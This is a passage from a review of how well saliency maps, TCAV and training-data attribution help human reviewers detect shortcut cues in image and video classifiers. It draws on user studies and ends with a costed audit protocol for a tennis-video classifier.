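- **False alarm.** The clean network's map against the flawed network's, on a picture with the cue. A high score means the clean network looks flawed.

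The ranges below cover plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. The figures in brackets are for guided backpropagation.

| Cue and pictures | Known cue | Unknown cue | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, hands | 0.65–0.67 (0.81) | 0.35–0.39 (0.75) | 0.51–0.55 (0.68) |
| Tag, knees | 0.47–0.51 (0.76) | 0.32–0.35 (0.66) | 0.45–0.47 (0.69) |
| Tag, dogs | 0.71–0.79 (0.88) | 0.39–0.42 (0.64) | 0.59–0.68 (0.73) |
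| Blur, hands | 0.19–0.21 (0.13) | 0.24–0.29 (0.64) | 0.47–0.49 (0.51) |
| Blur, knees | 0.13–0.18 (0.31) | 0.22–0.27 (0.67) | 0.33–0.38 (0.58) |
| Blur, dogs | 0.29–0.31 (0.35) | 0.33–0.38 (0.71) | 0.47–0.56 (0.73) |

The maps found the tag fairly well but barely found the blur. They also found stripes fairly well, with scores of 0.59 to 0.89 on hand X-rays for what seems to be the known-cue measure. The blur result is less certain, because another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for blur on the same X-rays, and the paper doesn't explain the conflict.

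Adebayo and colleagues' unknown-cue scores poorly support their conclusion that the maps are ineffective when the reviewer doesn't know the cue. The three gradient methods scored from 0.22 to 0.42, which is mostly weak similarity on the paper's scale, so the flawed and clean networks had visibly different maps. Only guided backpropagation gave clearly similar maps, and the 2018 study had already found that its maps barely depend on the network's weights.

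But a different map doesn't necessarily alert a reviewer to a problem. Maps from two clean networks trained from different random starting weights might differ just as much, and the paper gives no figure for that comparison. Reviewers also rarely have a clean network to compare with, and the map can't highlight the tag in a picture that doesn't contain it.

The false alarms are a stronger reason for caution. When the researchers compared the clean network's maps of the dog photographs with the mask that marks the tag, the scores were 0.73 to 0.81, about the same as the flawed network's 0.71 to 0.88. With plain gradients, the clean network's maps matched the tag slightly better than the flawed network's. The index may exaggerate these matches, since a faint map and a mostly black mask agree over most of the picture. Even so, a reviewer who sees a bright tag in a map can't conclude that the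 network relies on the tag.

### What 200 reviewers decided

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to assess dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible false cues and gave the other group no warning. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

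In some conditions, reviewers saw only the model's predictions. In others, they also saw SmoothGrad maps, a ranking of the training pictures that most influenced the prediction, or scores from TCAV, which measures how sensitive a label is to a concept illustrated by example pictures. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Clean model, not warned | Flawed model, not warned | Clean model, warned | Flawed model, warned |
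|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The paper emphasises that people who weren't warned never clearly rejected a flawed model, and that people who were warned did so only with TCAV. Among people who weren't warned, SmoothGrad still lowered the flawed model's median from 4 to 3, a statistically significant shift, and left the clean model's at 4. The training pictures didn't help people tell the two models apart.

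A company might delay a release because of a rating of 3, but its developers couldn't learn from the rating what to fix. The researchers asked participants for their reasons but report their results as ratings, so it isn't clear how many people identified the cue. Medians on a five-point scale are also coarse. Warned participants who saw only predictions gave the flawed model a higher median rating than the clean one, which suggests that a one-point difference can arise even when participants have no insight into the model.

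### What other user studies add

In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images and counted the 2022 ratings as a benefit, because maps made people less likely to recommend the biased model and more likely to recommend the normal one. Adebayo and colleagues interpreted the ratings less favourably, mainly because they looked for people to reject the biased model, while Müller looked for improvement over having no map.

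Of the 47 studies in the review that compared saliency maps with no explanation, 55% found a benefit, 30% a disadvantage and 70% no effect. The figures add up to more than 100% because one study can report several outcomes. The benefits were most consistent for bias detection. The choice of attribution method made surprisingly little difference overall.

One early success was with a classifier that researchers had deliberately biased to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. According to *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants saw ten predictions and said whether they trusted the model, then trusted it less after seeing explanations of the same predictions. But the model had only two classes and an obvious cue, and being asked the same question again may itself have made people more suspicious.

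Müller reports a study in which maps helped people recognise when a model relied on an artefact, but were less helpful for recognising when it did not. A reviewer's conclusion that nothing is wrong may therefore be less reliable than a conclusion that something is. Müller also reports confirmation bias in interviews with AI developers, some of whom stopped looking for other problems after finding an apparent one in a few examples. People also tend, according to Müller, to assume that the features behind correct predictions are relevant and those behind incorrect predictions are not. The tennis classifier's predictions are nearly always correct, so this assumption could lead a reviewer to accept the court as good evidence.

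The closest study on video tested inaccurate explanations rather than shortcuts. In *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), Nourani, Roy and colleagues asked people to review and query videos using a system that recognised activities and explained its answers. People performed significantly worse with inaccurate explanations than with accurate ones or none. Auditors should therefore check the accuracy of saliency maps before giving them to reviewers.

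People's opinions of a heatmap are a poor substitute for testing whether they can find anything with it. In *Quantitative Metrics for Evaluating Explanations of Video DeepFake Detectors* (2022), 34 people rated four ways of displaying heatmaps on ten deepfake videos. They preferred the more structured displays, such as one that adds up the scores within facial regions. That display is easier to read, but it could merge a small suspicious spot into a large, otherwise normal region.

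### Asking only yes or no

Reviewers can judge a map with a one-word answer. Lee, Payani and Chau (2024), in *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations*, collected such answers from 5,893 online participants across three image datasets. In one of these, Waterbirds, most of the training photographs show waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Participants saw each photograph with its Grad-CAM map and answered the question "Is the strong highlight mainly on the bird?"

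Two people judged each map. The researchers treated a map as relevant if both answered yes and irrelevant if both answered no, and they set aside maps with mixed answers. A pilot study had shown that a red overlay could hide the picture underneath, and that showing only the highlighted region made white areas hard to judge. The researchers therefore displayed both versions beside the original.

They then retrained the classifier to keep the relevant highlights and move away from the irrelevant ones. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 28.4% to 72.3%. With answers for only 500 of the 4,795 training photographs, accuracy still reached 69.7%, compared with 22.5% after ordinary extra training, so even these very simple answers were useful.

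The question is useful in an audit because it names the right evidence instead of the suspected cue, so a reviewer can answer no when the model relies on a logo that nobody thought to list. But the answer doesn't identify the logo, and the reviewer will answer yes if the cue is on the bird itself. Lee and colleagues also knew that the backgrounds were the problem, and they measured how much retraining helped rather than how often reviewers discovered an unknown shortcut.

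For the smile classifier in the same study, participants instead saw only the highlighted part of a face and said whether they could tell if the person was smiling. An auditor could adapt this to video by showing reviewers only the highlighted parts of a clip and asking what the person is doing. If reviewers see a court and a pair of shoes and answer "tennis", they should also say what they based their answer on, because people can use the same shortcut as the model.

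### Cues that a map can't show

Even a careful reviewer with an accurate map will miss cues that the map cannot show. The table gives examples for the tennis classifier, with tests that could reveal them.

| Cue | What the reviewer sees | A test that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A sponsor's logo that isn't in this clip | Highlights on something else | Add the logo, or trace the prediction to the training data |
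| A colour tint over the whole picture | Diffuse highlights, or highlights on ordinary objects | Change the tint of the whole clip |
| White clothing on the players | Highlights on the players | Recolour the clothing |
| The order of the frames | Highlights on whatever moves | Play the clip backwards |
| Playback speed | Highlights on whatever moves | Sample the frames at a different interval |

The planted blur, for example, covers most of the picture. A map can score the whole background highly, but a reviewer would more naturally blame the objects there than the blur. Automatic segmentation doesn't solve this. When Adebayo and colleagues tried it, it separated out the tag in only 25% of pictures and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

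A cue that overlaps the true evidence is even harder to detect because the map looks right. This might have been the case for the deepfake detector that flagged motionless mouths. Some cues are also too fine for people to see. *Towards Human-Understandable Visual Explanations* (2021) describes deepfake detectors for still images that rely on imperceptible high-frequency patterns. After the researchers removed these patterns, 69 of 84 participants mostly preferred the new model's heatmaps as closer to their own idea of why a picture was fake. The old heatmaps may have been just as accurate, even though nobody could see the evidence they pointed to.

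Order and speed have no location for a map to highlight. Suppose the tennis clips were recorded at 50 frames per second and all the others at 25. If the software samples every 32nd frame, the tennis frames are 0.64 seconds apart and the others 1.28. Everything in a tennis clip then moves about half as far between sampled frames, and the classifier could learn that as a sign of tennis. The map might highlight the players because they are moving, and a reviewer would see nothing wrong.

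Separate masks for where and when give the reviewer more information. But on datasets whose labels don't divide into a noun and a verb, Vasu and colleagues train the timing mask to favour frames with a lot of movement, so a reviewer who sees moving frames highlighted is partly seeing the effect of that training. The correlation between the mask and the amount of movement was 0.37, so the mask also responds to other things.

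### Tracing a prediction to the training data

The training data may contain a cue that is missing from the clip under review. Bacha and George (2025) demonstrated this in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* with a classifier for sheep and cows. They put a red square in the bottom right corner of the training pictures of sheep, but not the test pictures. The network learned to rely on the square, so it often labelled sheep without one as cows.

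On a misclassified sheep, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the animal. It could not have highlighted the square, because the picture had none. Bacha and George then used training-data attribution, which scores how much each training example affected a prediction. Their score compares two gradients:

S = (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

Here g₁ is the gradient of the error on a training picture with respect to the network's weights, and g₂ is the same for the test picture. The score runs from −1 to 1. When it is close to 1, a small training step that reduces the error on one picture should also reduce the error on the other, whereas a negative score means the step should increase the other's error.

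The highest-scoring training pictures showed sheep with the red square. To find out which part of these pictures mattered, Bacha and George computed how S changes with each pixel in a training picture. The resulting attribution map, of the training picture instead of the test picture, highlighted the square.

They also tested such maps on small pictures from the CIFAR-10 dataset. They kept 20% of a training picture's pixels, replaced the rest with the dataset's average colour and trained the network for one more step. The error on the test picture fell by 0.078 on average when they kept the highest-scoring pixels, and rose by 0.083 when they kept random ones. The maps therefore contain information about influence, although the red square is a very easy cue to recognise once highlighted.

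Adebayo and colleagues argued that ranking training pictures reveals a cue only if the reviewer starts from a picture that contains it. The sheep example is a partial answer, since Bacha and George started from an error on a picture without the cue. But the tennis classifier makes hardly any such errors on footage like its training data, so a reviewer would first have to find clips of tennis away from a court. The method also requires the training data and a backward pass for every training clip, which rules it out for most outside auditors.

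*Motion Attribution for Video Generation* (Wu, Paschalidou and colleagues, 2026) describes two complications that video adds when tracing a generator's output to its training clips. Scores for whole clips mix appearance with motion, so a training clip can rank highly just because it has a similar background. Without a correction, the scores also had a correlation of 0.78 with clip length.

Wu and colleagues gave all clips the same number of frames and weighted the network's error at each location by the amount of movement there. When they fine-tuned a generator on the top tenth of clips, it scored 47.6% for amount of movement with the weighting and 43.8% without it. The unweighted scores are also useful for a shortcut audit. If the suspected cue is a static court, the auditor wants to find clips that rank highly because of their background. Neither version has been tested on a video classifier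 with a planted shortcut.

### How long the viewing takes

A reviewer should watch each clip once without the map, to know what is in it, and once with the map. For 1,000 ten-second clips, that takes 20,000 seconds, or about 5.6 hours. For 1,000 one-hour videos, it takes 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. A second reviewer doubles both figures, which exclude time for answering questions.

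An audit may need fewer than 1,000 clips. The sponsor's logo appears in 2% of tennis clips, so a random sample of 149 has a 95% chance of including it at least once. Viewing them all twice takes 50 minutes. But if a reviewer notices the logo in only half the clips that show it, the sample needs 299 clips for a 95% chance that the reviewer notices it at least once. Viewing 299 one-hour videos twice would take 598 hours.

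Reviewers can manage long videos by watching excerpts. Two ten-second excerpts from each of the 1,000 one-hour videos would take 11.1 hours to view twice. One excerpt could come from the peak of the temporal profile and the other from a random point. The peak is an efficient choice if the map is right. The random excerpt is only a weak check because it covers 1/360 of the video. Neither excerpt would reveal a cue that works by accumulating over the hour.

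### A review protocol

The user studies suggest the following procedure.

1. Before anyone sees a map, write down what the model should use, which cues it might use instead and what result would count as a problem. For the tennis classifier, the first item is the stroke, and the list of cues might include the court, sponsors' logos, captions and the camera angle.
2. Obtain a clean model and one with a planted shortcut, and confirm by editing clips that each behaves as intended. If reviewers miss the planted shortcut, their failure to find anything in the audited model means little.
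3. Select clips at random, then add a separate set of errors and clips that contain each suspected cue. For the suspected cues, compute the map for the label that the cue would support.
4. Mix the three models' maps in random order. Hide which model each map comes from and whether the prediction was correct.
5. Tell half the reviewers about the suspected cues and leave the other half uninformed. The uninformed group may find something that the auditor didn't think of, while the informed group is better placed to check the list.
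6. Show the clip without the map first. Then show the map and the temporal profile, and ask reviewers to describe what stands out before they answer any yes-or-no question. Allow "can't tell" as an answer.
7. Have at least two people in each group judge every map independently, and keep all their answers.
8. Compare how often reviewers flagged each cue in the audited and clean models, then edit the clips to test any cue that stands out.

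Reviewers also need occasional attention checks. *Deepfake detection* (2020) used questions about what was visible in the previous video, which anyone who had watched it could answer.

Reviewers often disagree, and their disagreements are worth keeping. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) collected five ratings for each explanation from a pool of 24 trained annotators. The ratings often conflicted, so the researchers used the most common one for their automatic scoring system. That suits a study of typical preferences, but in an audit, one reviewer in five may be the only person who noticed a shortcut such as a logo. Lee and colleagues set aside mixed answers, which would lose the same evidence.

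What reviewers detect also depends on how the question is worded. Kazmierczak and colleagues asked annotators, among other things, whether an explanation matched how they would explain the prediction themselves. A map that correctly exposes a shortcut would score worse on this question than one that hides the shortcut behind a plausible highlight. Auditors should ask what the map highlights before asking whether the model is right.

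The clean model makes the reviewers' answers easier to interpret. Suppose reviewers see 200 maps from each model, on different random clips, and flag the court in 124 (62%) of the audited model's maps. If they also flag it in 110 (55%) of the clean model's maps, the difference is only seven points, with a standard error of about five, and could easily be chance. If they flag it in only 40 (20%), the difference is 42 points and the court is clearly worth testing.

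This protocol takes 13.3 hours of viewing in total for three models, with 200 ten-second clips per model and two groups of two reviewers who each watch every clip twice.
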